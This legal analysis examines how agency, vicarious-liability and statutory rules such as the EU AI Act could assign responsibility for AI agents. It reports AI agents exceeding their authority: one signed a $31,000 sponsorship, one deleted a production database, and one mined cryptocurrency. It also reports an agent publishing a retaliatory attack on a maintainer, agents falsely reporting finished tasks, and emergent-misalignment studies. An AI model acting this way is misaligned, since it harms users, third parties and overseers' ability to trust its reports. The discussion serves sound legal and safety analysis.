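Even if a court treated the hospital as the scheduling agent's employer, the hospital would not be liable for everything the agent did, because employers are vicariously liable only for wrongs within the scope of employment. If a human clerk hit a cyclist while driving to the coast on her day off, the hospital would owe the cyclist nothing. Current law does not make anyone vicariously liable for an AI itself, so this limit applies to an AI only by analogy, but anyone who proposes the analogy has to specify which acts fall within the AI's assigned task.

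Contracts have a separate limit, the agent's authority. A hospital clerk who signs a lease for a second scanner has probably exceeded her authority, so the lease may not bind the hospital. If she carelessly cancels an urgent scan, she is still acting within the scope of her employment, and the hospital is liable even though nobody authorised the carelessness. An AI can overstep in both ways, and a rule that works for one may work badly for the other.

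### Scope of employment, frolics and close connection

Under § 7.07 of the Restatement (Third) of Agency, employees act within the scope of employment when they perform assigned work or engage in a course of conduct subject to the employer's control. They act outside it when they pursue an independent course of conduct that they do not intend to serve any purpose of the employer. Carelessness does not take them outside it and, according to the official comments, neither does disregarding the employer's instructions.

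The Maine Supreme Judicial Court's *Tiffany Vargas et al. v. Riverbend Management LLC* (2024) applied this rule to a discrimination claim against the owner of a McDonald's restaurant. An employee at the drive-through had refused to give two customers a cup of ice. When one of them later called out to him in the car park, he swore at them and used a racial slur. He was at work and under his employer's control, but the court held that the slur was an independent course of conduct and the employer was not liable. The court also considered that the restaurant had a zero-tolerance policy, trained its staff on it, had received no earlier complaints about this man and dismissed him within a week.

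The Restatement's examples show how quickly an employee can begin to act outside the scope of employment. A junior restaurant manager, whose job includes handling complaints, slams his fist into a stack of trays during an argument with a customer, and a tray injures the customer. The restaurant is liable for that injury, but it would not be liable if the manager followed the customer into the car park and assaulted him there.

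Lawyers often call the second kind of conduct a frolic. The word comes from *Joel v Morison*, an English case of 1834 about a servant driving his master's cart. The master was liable if the servant merely went out of his way while on his master's business, which lawyers now call a detour, but not if the servant was on "a frolic of his own".

English courts now ask whether the wrong was so closely connected with what the employee was authorised to do that they can fairly regard it as done in the course of employment. Under this test, the company running a school boarding house was liable in *Lister v Hesley Hall* (2001) for sexual abuse by its warden, whose job was to care for the boys. An employee's purpose still matters. In 2020 the UK Supreme Court held that the supermarket chain Morrisons was not liable for an auditor who published his colleagues' payroll data, because he was pursuing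 a grudge against the company.

### Applying these tests to an AI

A court can't easily find that an AI left its work for personal reasons. In another of the Restatement's examples, a truck driver loses his temper when a car behind him flashes its headlights, so he stops and threatens the other driver with a pipe. A court can say that he stopped working to pursue his own quarrel, but the hospital's scheduling agent has no quarrels or errands that a court would recognise. The test in *Engler v. Gulf Interstate*, an Arizona case about an employee's driving on a business trip, makes it even harder to place an AI's conduct outside the scope of employment. Conduct falls outside that scope only if it does not further the employer's purposes and is also beyond the employer's control or right of control, and a hospital never loses its right to switch the scheduler off.

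An AI's instructions are also short and open-ended. "Keep the scanner busy" could cover thousands of different actions, including the one that harmed the patient. Under the older Restatement (Second), the answer depended on whether the act was of the kind the employee was hired to perform, whether it happened at roughly the authorised time and place, and whether employees of that sort commonly did such things. But an AI agent runs at any hour on a computer that could be anywhere, and there is no settled custom for what scheduling agents do.

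Finally, an AI may break a limit in order to finish the job. Human employees do this too, and their employers are usually liable. In *Limpus v London General Omnibus Company* (1862), a bus driver blocked a rival's bus although his employer had forbidden it. The company was liable because he was doing its business, though improperly. IMDA mentions a coding agent that deleted a company's production database despite safeguards, which resembles the bus driver's case. Its other example is an agent that began diverting computer processors to mine cryptocurrency. A human employee who did this and kept the coins would be on a frolic. The agent had no use for the coins, so it is unclear whose purpose it was serving.

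If courts applied the human tests literally, they would therefore treat nearly all of an AI's misconduct as within scope. That would help injured strangers, but a user who had carefully set limits on the AI would get little benefit from those limits.

### Yao's three kinds of interaction

*Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) examines the plan connecting the AI with a human rather than the AI's purposes. It draws on the philosopher Michael Bratman's account, in which people act together when they intend the joint activity, their individual plans interlock, they respond to one another and stay committed, and all of them know this. Yao does not think current AI systems meet these conditions. But the systems behave enough like planning partners that users delegate to them and check less, and harm can follow when the supposed shared plan fails.

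Yao sorts interactions into tool use, joint planning and autonomous drift, and divides joint planning by whether the human or the AI sets the direction.

| Interaction | Example | Doctrine | Who is likely to be liable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool use | A search query, where the human controls each step | Product defects and failure to warn | Whoever those ordinary rules identify |
| Joint planning, AI carries out a human's goal | An agent told to book a flight | Control test for independent contractors | Developer or deployer for dangerous methods, with a share for a user who knowingly approved them |
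| Joint planning, human follows the AI's advice | Lawyers who filed court opinions invented by ChatGPT | Professional malpractice and negligent misrepresentation | Depends on whether the system disclosed its uncertainty and sources |
| Autonomous drift | A companion chatbot that moves unprompted towards encouraging self-harm | Frolic, then strict product liability | Developer |

A court would classify the harmful step rather than the whole incident, by asking four questions about the log:

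1. Does it contain a goal set by a human?
2. Does a chain of declared subgoals or tool calls connect that goal to the harmful step, as means to an end?
3. Was the step within the agent's declared capabilities and its permissions?
4. Did it cross a high-risk boundary without confirmation, for instance by being irreversible, legally consequential or harmful to a third party?

An unauthorised step still counts as joint planning if it was a means to the human's goal. It counts as drift if no chain of means connects it to that goal, or if the agent pursued a new final aim. The answer to the fourth question determines whether the agent should have asked first, but does not by itself settle whether the step was joint planning or drift.

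The log is a timestamped record of inputs, outputs, tool calls, intermediate reasoning and changes to the system. With it, a court can see what happened without examining the model's weights or guessing what the user intended. The company most likely to be liable often controls the log, so Yao would let courts treat missing or selective logs as evidence of defective design and shift the burden of proof. The log's declared subgoals may also be inaccurate, because the model writes them. In the OpenClaw experiments, agents sometimes reported finishing tasks they had not finished, so a record of tool calls is better evidence than the agent's explanation of them.

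The borrowed doctrines also offer victims less than they appear to, because an AI cannot pay damages. After a human frolic, the victim can still sue the employee, and a business that hires an independent contractor escapes liability partly because the victim can sue the contractor. Yao responds by arguing that a system able to drift without checking back is defectively designed. That may be right, but it is a product liability argument, and the law of frolics only releases the user from liability. Yao acknowledges that nobody has yet tested the framework against court decisions.

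### The Davos sponsorship

According to The Star's *AI agents* (2026), a republished New York Times report, Sebastian Heyneman, the founder of a tiny start-up in San Francisco, wanted to speak at the World Economic Forum in Davos. One January evening he asked an AI agent to arrange it and went to bed. The agent used Tasklet, an automation platform built by the start-up Shortwave. While he slept, it did the following:

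1. It searched the internet for people connected with the event.
2. It sent them text messages.
3. It negotiated for a speaking slot, or at least for coffee with people he wanted to meet. One long conversation was with a businessman in Switzerland.
4. It agreed to pay 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000, for a corporate sponsorship.

Heyneman could not pay, and the agreement went against his original instructions. The authority he gave the agent covered the first three steps, because arranging a talk requires finding people and negotiating with them. The agent could also have asked what a sponsorship cost, since asking would not have committed him to anything. It exceeded that authority by accepting the sponsorship, because a request from the founder of a tiny company to arrange a talk does not reasonably include permission to spend $31,000. A 20-franc booking fee might have been different,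 so the limit depends on the size of the commitment as well as its kind.

Yao classifies the sponsorship as joint planning, because the agent chose it to get Heyneman to Davos. Heyneman set the goal but not the method, much as someone hiring an independent contractor would. The developer, tool supplier or deployer may therefore be liable if it let the agent agree to payments without a spending cap or a confirmation step. Heyneman would share the blame if he had knowingly given the agent blanket authority to make contracts. Yao notes that coding tools such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex already ask for approval before some technical operations, and wants similar checks before legally important ones.

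Andrew Lee, the founder of Shortwave, told CBS News' *AI "agents" can do your shopping. Should you let them?* that such problems can arise when a user's prompt contains conflicting instructions. In the New York Times report that The Star republished, he also suggested letting an agent draft any number of emails but requiring it to check before sending any. Applied to text messages, that rule would have stopped Heyneman's agent at the second step, before it contacted anyone. That would have been safe, but he would have woken up to many unsent drafts. Yao's rule is better suited to overnight work because it would interrupt the agent only when it was about to commit him to something.

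Yao analyses the case as a tort, although the loss came from the agent's promise. A court would probably first ask whether that promise bound Heyneman. If the agent had no actual authority, the organisers would need to show apparent authority, based on something Heyneman himself had said or done. Letting the agent negotiate for him might be enough for a small expense, but it is weak evidence that the agent could agree to a sponsorship. No court had to decide the question. The organisers threatened to bar Heyneman from the event, and he ended up paying nearly €4,000 just to attend.

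### The attack on a software maintainer

Scott Shambaugh is a volunteer who maintains matplotlib, a widely used package for the programming language Python. In February 2026 he rejected a code change from an AI agent called MJ Rathbun. According to the Casualty Actuarial Society's *The STEM Hero at the Front Lines of the AI Revolution*, he was following a policy that required human contribution. The agent then published a 1,100-word post attacking him personally.

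The agent's owner, who was both its deployer and its user, later came forward anonymously. Shambaugh's account, The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, reproduces the owner's explanation. The agent ran on OpenClaw, and its main job was to find and fix bugs in scientific software and submit the fixes. The owner had also told it to blog frequently about its work and to document its dealings on GitHub, the site where programmers share code. When the agent mentioned someone's comment, the owner usually replied with something like "you respond, dont ask me". The owner denied ordering the attack or reading it before publication.

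If the owner ordered the attack, the agent did not go beyond its assigned task. Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent acted on its own, a 20% chance that the owner directed or approved the attack, and a 5% chance that a human wrote it while pretending to be an AI.

On that most likely version, much of what the agent did was its job. It was supposed to respond to comments and blog about its dealings on GitHub, and it did both in the post, viciously. The closest of the Restatement's examples is the manager who slams the trays while handling a complaint. The owner would also look worse than the McDonald's restaurant in Maine. The agent's personality file contained an instruction not to be an "asshole", but it also described the agent as a programming god and contained an instruction not to stand down. When the agent reported negative reactions, the owner told it to act more professionally,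 and then left it running for six days after the attack. On these facts, a court would probably find that a human employee's post was within the scope of employment.

Yao divides the incident into stages. Giving the agent its job was joint planning, writing the attack moved towards drift, and publishing it was a step that needed confirmation. But Shambaugh believes the post was meant to shame him into accepting the code. Almost any bad act can be a means to a broad enough goal, and if Shambaugh is right, the attack was a means to the owner's goal of getting fixes accepted. Yao's second question would then classify it as joint planning.

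Yao would base the owner's liability on how much freedom the owner knowingly gave the agent and whether the owner ignored warning signs. Choosing an autonomous mode increases a user's share of the fault, but in Yao's view it does not permit an agent to publish false accusations about other people. The developer or deployer may be primarily liable for allowing publication without review. Here, that liability would fall mostly on the owner, who had set up open-source software and switched between models from several companies so that none of them could see everything the agent did. None of them would have had a complete log either.

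The agent's task is also harder to define because the personality file contained text inviting the agent to rewrite it. The owner did not know when the lines about not standing down and championing free speech had been added or changed. If the file's current instructions define the task, an agent can expand its own task by editing them. It seems more sensible to start from what the owner originally allowed, including the owner's decision to let the agent edit the file and not to check the changes.

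### *Quoine v. B2C2*

Sometimes the legal result depends on what a party knew when it acted. In *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), the Singapore Court of Appeal had to decide whose knowledge counts when software makes the contract and no human is watching.

Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange, and B2C2 traded on it using software designed almost entirely by one of B2C2's directors, Maxime Boonen. Boonen had included a fallback price of 10 bitcoin for one ether, another cryptocurrency, for use when the exchange had too few orders to supply a price. In April 2017 Quoine changed some passwords but forgot to update its own trading program, which lost access to outside prices, and orders on the exchange ran low. The exchange's software then calculated that two customers might not be able to repay ether they had borrowed, and automatically bought ether for them at the best price available. That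 price came from B2C2's fallback, and 13 trades went through at about 250 times the market rate. Quoine cancelled them the next day, and B2C2 sued.

Quoine argued that the contracts were invalid because the customers had made a mistake. Ordinarily, one side's mistake about a term can undo a contract if the other side knew of it. The majority held that the customers' mistake was not about a term and that B2C2 lacked the necessary knowledge. Both sides' programs were deterministic (the same input always produced the same output), so the court looked at the programmer's state of mind. It asked whether Boonen had known, or should have known, that only a mistaken party would ever accept his price, and whether he was trying to exploit such a mistake.

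The relevant period ran from the programming until the contract was made, so B2C2 could not have protected itself by discovering the mistake and quietly leaving the software running. But Boonen had not foreseen what happened. Asia Law Network cites an email headed "Major Quoine database breakdown, please call us urgently" as evidence that he had no sinister intent. Quoine lost on the contract claim but won on a separate claim about whether it held the bitcoin on trust.

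The Robotics Law Journal (2020) reports that Lord Mance, the sole dissenter, proposed adapting equity, the branch of law that lets judges relieve people of unfair bargains. He would have let a court undo a trade if a reasonable person who knew the circumstances would have seen at once that something had gone fundamentally wrong, even if no human noticed until later. The majority objected that the parties had chosen to trade through software without reserving a right to a final check of the terms, and that courts should not create that right for them.

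The majority's reasoning depends on the programs doing only what somebody had programmed them to do. Boonen chose 10 bitcoin, but nobody at Shortwave chose 24,000 francs. A court that looked for the relevant knowledge in the mind of whoever wrote Heyneman's agent would find very little, and Heyneman himself was asleep. Lord Mance's test avoids this problem because it works even if nobody knew anything, but it protects people only from absurd bargains. It would help less in Davos, where the price of the sponsorship may have been normal, even if it was more than Heyneman could afford.

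### Is everything within scope, or only what somebody asked for?

One extreme answer is that everything an AI does is within scope, because it has no purposes of its own. Huberman (2021), in *A Theory of Vicarious Liability for Autonomous-Machine-Caused Harm*, gives the best argument for this, though he does not go that far himself. He argues that autonomous machines, unlike human agents, have no interests of their own that may conflict with their principals' interests, so the law can treat their acts as extensions of the deployer's. He is replying to David Vladeck, who warned that the agency relationship may break down once a machine decides for itself what to do. Huberman points out that employers are already liable for acts they never authorised. In *Bazley v. Curry*, the Supreme Court of Canada held a care facility liable for an employee's sexual abuse of children, because the job had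 given him a special opportunity to commit it.

Lior's argument about loyalty had the same weakness, because an AI without purposes of its own may still serve somebody else's. If everything the scheduling agent did were within scope, the hospital would be responsible for tendencies that the vendor had trained into it.

Huberman limits the deployer's liability to harm within the characteristic risk of the task. He imagines a self-driving car, programmed to experiment with saving energy, that starts its engine in a garage to recharge the battery and kills a passenger with carbon monoxide. Such a death may fall outside the risks of driving, in which case the deployer would not be liable. Huberman leaves open whether the deployer is the car's owner or its manufacturer. The limit is reasonable for an owner, but it seems odd to excuse a manufacturer that programmed the car to experiment.

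The opposite extreme is that nothing unrequested is within scope. One argument for this is that users haven't consented to unrequested actions. Heyneman never asked for a sponsorship and had no chance to refuse one. Users can weigh the risks of what they request, but not of everything the software might do. Freeing them from responsibility for unrequested actions would also shift losses towards companies that can add spending caps and confirmation steps.

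But people use agents so that they don't have to request each step. Heyneman did not ask for any particular text message, and if one had won him a free speaking slot, he would presumably have taken it. Under this rule, users could keep the benefits of actions they didn't request while disowning the losses. IMDA's working group left open who should bear the cost of unforeseeable actions, but suggested that it may matter whether risks fall on those who get the benefits. The rule would also reward users for giving vague instructions, since MJ Rathbun's owner, who gave the agent almost no guidance, would escape responsibility more easily than someone who had supervised it closely.

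The consent argument is much stronger for contracts than for injuries. Someone negotiating with an agent can ask the principal to confirm a large promise before relying on it, as the businessman in Switzerland could have done. Shambaugh could not have asked MJ Rathbun's owner anything, because he did not know who the owner was. It would therefore make sense to interpret an AI's authority narrowly when it makes promises, but the scope of its task broadly when it harms people who never agreed to deal with it. Under that approach, the sponsorship would not bind Heyneman, but MJ Rathbun's owner would be liable for the post if it was defamatory.

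## How do statutes divide duties, and when does retraining shift them?

A legislature can attach duties to a role in advance instead of leaving courts to work out whom an AI was acting for and whether it kept to its task. Anyone who drives on a British road, for example, must have insurance, even if they never promised anyone they would. Statutes on AI likewise give a company the duties of a seller or a user when it sells or uses a particular kind of system, and the AI doesn't have to agree. This works only if companies can tell which role they hold, which becomes difficult when one company changes a system that another has made.

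### Providers and deployers under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act entered into force in August 2024. Eduverse's *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy* reproduces the Act's current definitions. A provider develops an AI system or a general-purpose AI model, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name or trademark, whether or not it charges. A deployer uses an AI system under its own authority for anything other than a personal, non-professional activity.

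A company can be a provider without having trained anything. Intercom is the provider of Fin as an AI system, and the furniture shop is the deployer. The unnamed developer is the provider of the underlying model if it has put that model on the EU market. The shop's customer is neither a provider nor a deployer.

The heaviest duties concern high-risk systems. Some of these are safety components of products that already need outside approval, such as certain medical devices. Others do jobs listed in the Act's Annex III, such as screening job applicants. Handling returns is not on the list, so Fin is probably not high-risk. A hiring tool like the one in *Mobley v. Workday* would be. If a vendor sold one to a European supermarket, the main duties would fall as follows:

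| Matter | Vendor, as provider | Supermarket, as deployer |
|---|---|---|
| Risk | Manage risks throughout the system's life | Follow the instructions; suspend use and alert the vendor if a risk appears |
| Data | Check the quality of training and test data | Supply relevant input data, where it controls the input |
| Information | Write technical documentation and instructions | Tell staff and applicants that it uses the system |
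| Records | Build in automatic logging | Keep the logs it controls for at least six months |
| Human oversight | Design the system so that a person can understand, override and stop it | Assign trained people who have the authority to do so |
| Approval | Complete a conformity assessment, a formal check against the Act's requirements | No equivalent duty |

The vendor has to make human oversight possible, and the supermarket has to make sure someone carries it out. The vendor might build a screen that shows why an applicant was ranked low and lets a recruiter reverse the ranking. The supermarket must then assign that job to a recruiter who is competent to do it and allowed to override the software. Either company can undermine the other's efforts, because even a good recruiter can do little if the vendor's tool displays only a score or the supermarket assigns 900 applications to review by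 the end of the day.

This division fairly closely matches who controls what in practice, because only the vendor can change the design and only the supermarket can decide how many recruiters to employ and what to tell them.

### Duties in force and duties postponed

None of the high-risk duties apply yet. They were due on August 2, 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them a few days beforehand. The technical standards that companies were supposed to follow were late, and so were the national authorities that were supposed to supervise them. The timetable is now:

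| Duty | Who owes it | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid prohibited practices; support staff in learning about AI | Providers and deployers | February 2, 2025 |
| Document general-purpose models and have a copyright policy | Model providers | August 2, 2025 |
| Make sure people know they are dealing with an AI | Mainly providers | August 2, 2026 |
| Avoid making sexual images of real people without consent, or child sexual abuse material | Providers and deployers, on different terms | December 2, 2026 |
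| Meet the high-risk requirements for Annex III jobs, such as hiring | Providers and deployers | December 2, 2027 |
| Meet the high-risk requirements for AI in regulated products | Providers and deployers | August 2, 2028 |

Under the Omnibus's softened duty, providers and deployers must also take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, but need not guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level.

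The ban on sexual images, which began to apply this month, divides responsibility more carefully than most of the Act. A provider breaks it by releasing a system that is intended to make such images, or one that foreseeably and repeatedly makes them and lacks reasonable safeguards. A deployer breaks it only by using a system to make such images. The regulation's preamble adds that a provider that still controls its system, for instance through a website, might have to watch for misuse, and that the corrections expected of a provider depend on how it released the system. A company that has published its weights therefore does not have to take measures that are no longer possible for it.

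High-risk systems already on the market when the new dates arrive will stay exempt until their design changes significantly, although systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030. This gives a vendor a reason to release its hiring tool before December 2027 and then leave the design alone. Software that its maker retrains every few weeks could lose the exemption if regulators count retraining as a significant design change.

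### Three ways to become the provider of a high-risk system

Article 25 of the AI Act deals with companies that change or rebrand somebody else's system. The European Commission's *Article 25* summarises three triggers, any of which makes a distributor, importer, deployer or other third party the provider of a high-risk system:

1. It puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market.
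2. It substantially modifies a high-risk system, which remains high-risk.
3. It changes the intended purpose of a system that was not high-risk, so that it becomes high-risk.

A recruitment agency would become the provider if it sold the vendor's hiring tool under its own brand. As worded in Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers*, this rule allows a contract to allocate the obligations differently, so the agency and the vendor could agree that the vendor would keep them.

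A modification is substantial if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the original conformity assessment and it either affects the system's compliance or changes the purpose for which the provider assessed the system. The amount of computing doesn't matter. If the vendor said in its assessment that it would retrain the tool every month on new applications, and tested the effects, the monthly retraining would not be a substantial modification. If the supermarket obtained the model and retrained it once on the records of staff it had promoted, that could easily be a substantial modification, because nobody had assessed whether the new version was accurate or biased.

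Changing a system's purpose may require no retraining. If the furniture shop added a paragraph to Fin's system prompt telling it to rank applicants for a warehouse job, it would be using Fin for an Annex III purpose that Intercom had not intended. Once Article 25 applies, the shop would become the provider of a high-risk system and would need a risk-management process, technical documentation and a conformity assessment for software whose weights it cannot see.

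The amended Article 25 is meant to help a new provider in this position. The original provider stops being the provider of that specific system, but it must cooperate closely with the new one. This includes supplying enough technical documentation to assess compliance, disclosing known limitations and ways the system fails, and giving targeted access for testing. None of this applies if the original provider has clearly specified that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one. Intercom could therefore avoid the duty by adding a sentence to its documentation, and most suppliers of general business software have good reason to do so. The shop would then have a provider's duties but no right to the information it needs to perform them. That may be intended, since it should lead the shop not to use Fin for hiring.

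A provider of a high-risk system must also have a written agreement with each supplier of a model, tool or other component, setting out the information and technical access the supplier will give. MLex's *EU lawmakers set to agree on tighter value chain duties* reported that the negotiators wanted the cooperation duties to cover providers of general-purpose models and breaches to be punishable. The final text exempts suppliers of free, open-source tools, but not suppliers of general-purpose models. Read literally, it would require a written agreement even between a developer that has published its weights and a company that downloaded them without telling anybody. Breaches can bring fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

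The Omnibus postponed the part of the Act that contains Article 25, so until December 2027 at the earliest, nobody becomes a provider under that article by rebranding, modifying or repurposing an AI system.

### The one-third rule for general-purpose models

The duties on general-purpose models already apply, and they have a separate rule for retraining. The European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, published in July 2025, explain how it interprets the Act. According to *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025), a company that modifies someone else's model may become the provider of a new one if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk (roughly, the risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models). The Commission decides case by case,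 but generally presumes a significant change if the modification used more than a third of the computing used to train the original.

Engineers measure this computing in floating-point operations, or single steps of arithmetic. If a developer trained a model with 3×10²⁵ operations, the threshold for anyone who retrains it is 10²⁵. A company that retrained the model with 1.2×10²⁵ operations (40% of the original amount) would cross that threshold, while one that used 5×10²⁴ (about 17%) would not.

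Developers often keep the original figure secret. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 27* explains that a trainer who does not know the figure and cannot estimate it should use a fixed line instead. For a model with systemic risk, that line is a third of 10²⁵ operations, or about 3.3×10²⁴. For any other general-purpose model, it is a third of 10²³. The company that used 5×10²⁴ operations is below the line if it knows that the developer used 3×10²⁵, but above the fixed line if it can neither find out nor estimate the developer's figure. A developer can therefore spare its customers a lot of paperwork by publishing its figure.

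The rule applies only to companies other than the original provider. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) notes that when the original provider retrains its own model, however heavily, the result is still the same model. The provider keeps its duties throughout, so this creates no gap in responsibility.

A company whose retraining crosses the threshold usually has duties only for what it changed. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* says that the company's documentation, training data summary and copyright policy need to cover only the additional computing and data. If the original model posed a systemic risk, however, the company takes on all the duties for such models and must notify the Commission.

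Very few companies will cross this threshold. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says that modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances. A Commission spokesperson, quoted in The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*, explained that many European businesses modify existing models and should not be "unduly burdened" for a small change. A numerical threshold also lets those businesses check whether they count as providers without hiring a lawyer. But it measures how much work the trainer did, and regulators usually care more about how that work changed the model.

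### Small retraining runs that changed behaviour broadly

Experiments on what researchers call emergent misalignment show how much those two things can differ. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues retrained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding examples whose answers contained security flaws and did not mention them. They then asked it open-ended questions unrelated to code. On a selected set of these questions, the retrained model gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time, including some that called for AI to enslave humans. The original model gave no such answers to those questions.

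In a second version of the experiment, the code had the same kind of flaws, but the user had asked for insecure code to use in a security class, and the effect disappeared. The flaws alone therefore did not cause the effect, and someone checking only the code would have found little difference between the harmful and harmless training sets. In a follow-up published in *Nature* in January 2026, Betley and colleagues reported misaligned answers in as many as half of cases.

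A rough calculation shows how small such a run is. Training a model of this kind takes about six operations per weight for each token (a word or part of a word). When someone retrains the same model in the same way, the number of weights doesn't change, so the ratio of retraining operations to original operations equals the ratio of tokens. Suppose the developer used 15 trillion tokens and 3×10²⁵ operations. If each of the 6,000 examples has 500 tokens, the retraining uses 3 million tokens, one five-millionth of the original number, and therefore takes 6×10¹⁸ operations. The trainer would need 5 trillion tokens to reach the Commission's threshold of 10²⁵ operations.

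*Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (Turner, Soligo and colleagues, 2025) shows that even less retraining can produce the effect. It used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a low-compute method that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones. After training on data such as bad medical advice, models gave misaligned answers up to 40% of the time, and the effect appeared in a model with only half a billion weights.

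These results come from data chosen to contain hidden harm and questions likely to expose a change, so they do not mean that most retraining is dangerous. A company that retrains a model on honest customer-service records may see no such change. Small runs can also make a model safer. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (OpenAI, 2025) reported that a few hundred harmless examples were enough to restore a misaligned model's behaviour. The amount of computing used in retraining is a poor guide to whether it makes a model more dangerous or safer.

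The one-third threshold is only a presumption, so the Commission could still apply its case-by-case test. But that test would not clearly cover the retrained GPT-4o either. The model could do much the same tasks as before, so its generality and capabilities had hardly changed. Its tendency to do harm had changed, but that counts only if it alters the systemic risk, which the Act links to the most capable models. A small customer-service model that became hostile after retraining would probably not be covered at all.

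Article 25 works better here because it depends on whether a system still complies, whatever the size of the change. From December 2027, a trainer who made a hiring tool behave erratically by retraining it on a few thousand examples could become its provider. But that protection covers only high-risk systems. For a system like Fin, the developer runs its safety tests before the retraining, and the general-purpose rules don't require anyone to check whether the results still hold afterwards unless the retraining was enormous. The Commission could close much of this gap by asking every commercial trainer to rerun the developer's published safety tests and report the differences. That would cost far more than retraining on 6,000 examples, but far less than meeting a provider's full duties.

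### The Ultraman model in Hangzhou

The Hangzhou Internet Court, which later dismissed Liang's claim about the chatbot's promise, has dealt with a very small retraining run made by a user. According to CMS's *Shanghai Xinchuanghua Cultural Development Co. Ltd. v Hangzhou Shuimu Intelligent Technology*, the claimant was a company that held the copyright in Ultraman, a Japanese science-fiction hero, and the defendant operated an AI platform. Users could upload pictures to the platform, train a LoRA on them and share the result. Other users could then combine an Ultraman LoRA with a general image model to generate new pictures of him.

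The platform argued that it was neutral because it had combined open-source models with a training tool and its users had supplied the pictures. It also argued that the disclaimers in its user agreement and its procedure for removing material after complaints qualified it for the "safe harbour" that protects online services from liability for what users post.

In September 2024 the court agreed that the platform had not itself infringed the copyright, but held it liable for contributing to its users' infringement. Hogan Lovells lists the court's reasons:

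- The platform was a commercial service that adapted open-source models and earned money from memberships, so it should have understood what people used it for.
- Ultraman is famous, and the platform displayed the models on its homepage under "Recommendations" and "IP Works", so the infringement was obvious.
- An ordinary image model gives unpredictable results, but the LoRA reproduced Ultraman reliably, so the platform could have foreseen the infringement.
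- The platform rewarded users for publishing models.
- It had said it would not review uploads, had no clearly visible channel for complaints, and began blocking material only after the claimant sued, although it had evidently been able to do so earlier.

The court ordered the platform to delete the infringing images and models and pay 30,000 yuan, a tenth of what the claimant requested. The Hangzhou Intermediate People's Court upheld the result that December and rejected a further claim of unfair competition.

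Neither court asked how much computing the users had needed. The platform's duty depended on what it knew, what it earned and what it could have stopped, which is much closer to negligence law than to the Commission's guidelines. This approach can apply to a tiny retraining run, but a platform can't be sure in advance what it has to do. Chambers' *Intellectual Property 2026* (2026) describes a similar case that a Shanghai court decided in November 2025, about Medusa, a character from another series. The court held the user liable but cleared the platform, because the platform had a complaints mechanism and copyright terms in its user agreement, and there was no evidence that it was at fault.

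The Hangzhou court emphasized predictability, so its reasoning would be harder to apply to emergent misalignment. The Ultraman LoRA did exactly what its trainer wanted, but a model that becomes hostile after training on flawed code does something its trainer may never have imagined. A platform hosting such a model would have a stronger argument that it could not have predicted the harm. That argument is weaker than it was in 2024, since anyone who runs a retraining service can now read about this effect.

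Hogan Lovells points out that the court did not decide how to divide liability among the platform, the developer of the original model, the suppliers of training data and the users. The claimant had sued only the platform.

### One responsible company for each self-driving car

The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires one company to take responsibility for how a self-driving car drives, even when many companies are involved. This "authorised self-driving entity", usually the manufacturer or the software developer, must be in place before the government authorises a model of car to drive itself. The entity must show that it has the money and competence for the job. If the car drives badly, the government can fine the entity or withdraw the authorisation.

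The Act calls the person in the driving seat the user-in-charge. While the car is driving itself, she cannot be prosecuted for the way it drives, so she is not convicted of speeding if the software misreads a sign. She must still be fit to take over, and she loses the protection if she does not do so within a set period after the car signals her to. She also remains responsible for things like insurance. Interface's *An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025), a think-tank briefing, explains that an earlier statute, from 2018, covers compensation. Under it, the insurer pays the victim promptly and can then try to recover the money from whichever company was responsible.

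This arrangement serves some of the same functions as an employment contract. It names the party in charge, defines the task and specifies when control passes from one party to another. It also involves consent, since a company has to accept the role of authorised entity before the car can go on sale.

Interface proposes extending the principle to AI agents through five levels of autonomy. At levels 1 and 2, the agent does narrow tasks under close supervision and the user is mostly liable. At levels 3 and 4, responsibility begins to shift towards the companies that supply the agent's decision-making. At level 5, the agent decides and acts with little human involvement, and developers and providers bear most of the liability. A request for the user's approval would work like the car's request that the driver take over.

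The proposal is sensible for choosing between users and companies, but it groups the companies together as the "developer", which leaves open whether Intercom or the maker of the original model should answer for Fin. That question does not arise under the Automated Vehicles Act because one company can test a whole car on a task the government has defined and vouch for it before release. Vouching for an agent would be much harder if the furniture shop can reprogram it with a paragraph of English and connect it to a new payment service the same afternoon. An authorised entity might be feasible for an agent with a fixed job and fixed tools, and the hospital's scheduler is closer to that than OpenClaw is.

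### Colorado's developers and deployers

Colorado passed a broad AI statute in 2024, but repealed it before it took effect and replaced it with a law whose duties mostly concern information. Morrison Foerster's *Colorado Hits Reset* (2026) reports that the governor signed the replacement on May 14, 2026, and that it takes effect on January 1, 2027. According to EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law*, the new law dropped the duty of care to avoid algorithmic discrimination and the requirements for deployers to run risk-management programmes and assess the impact of their systems.

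The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* covers technology that materially influences important decisions about a person in seven areas, including jobs, housing, lending and health care. A developer must give deployers a description of the intended uses, known limitations and kinds of training data, along with instructions for monitoring and human review. It must also tell them about updates likely to affect the results. A deployer must tell people that it uses the technology. If the decision goes against someone, the deployer must explain the technology's part in it within 30 days and offer a chance to correct wrong data. It must also offer a human review, as far as is commercially reasonable.

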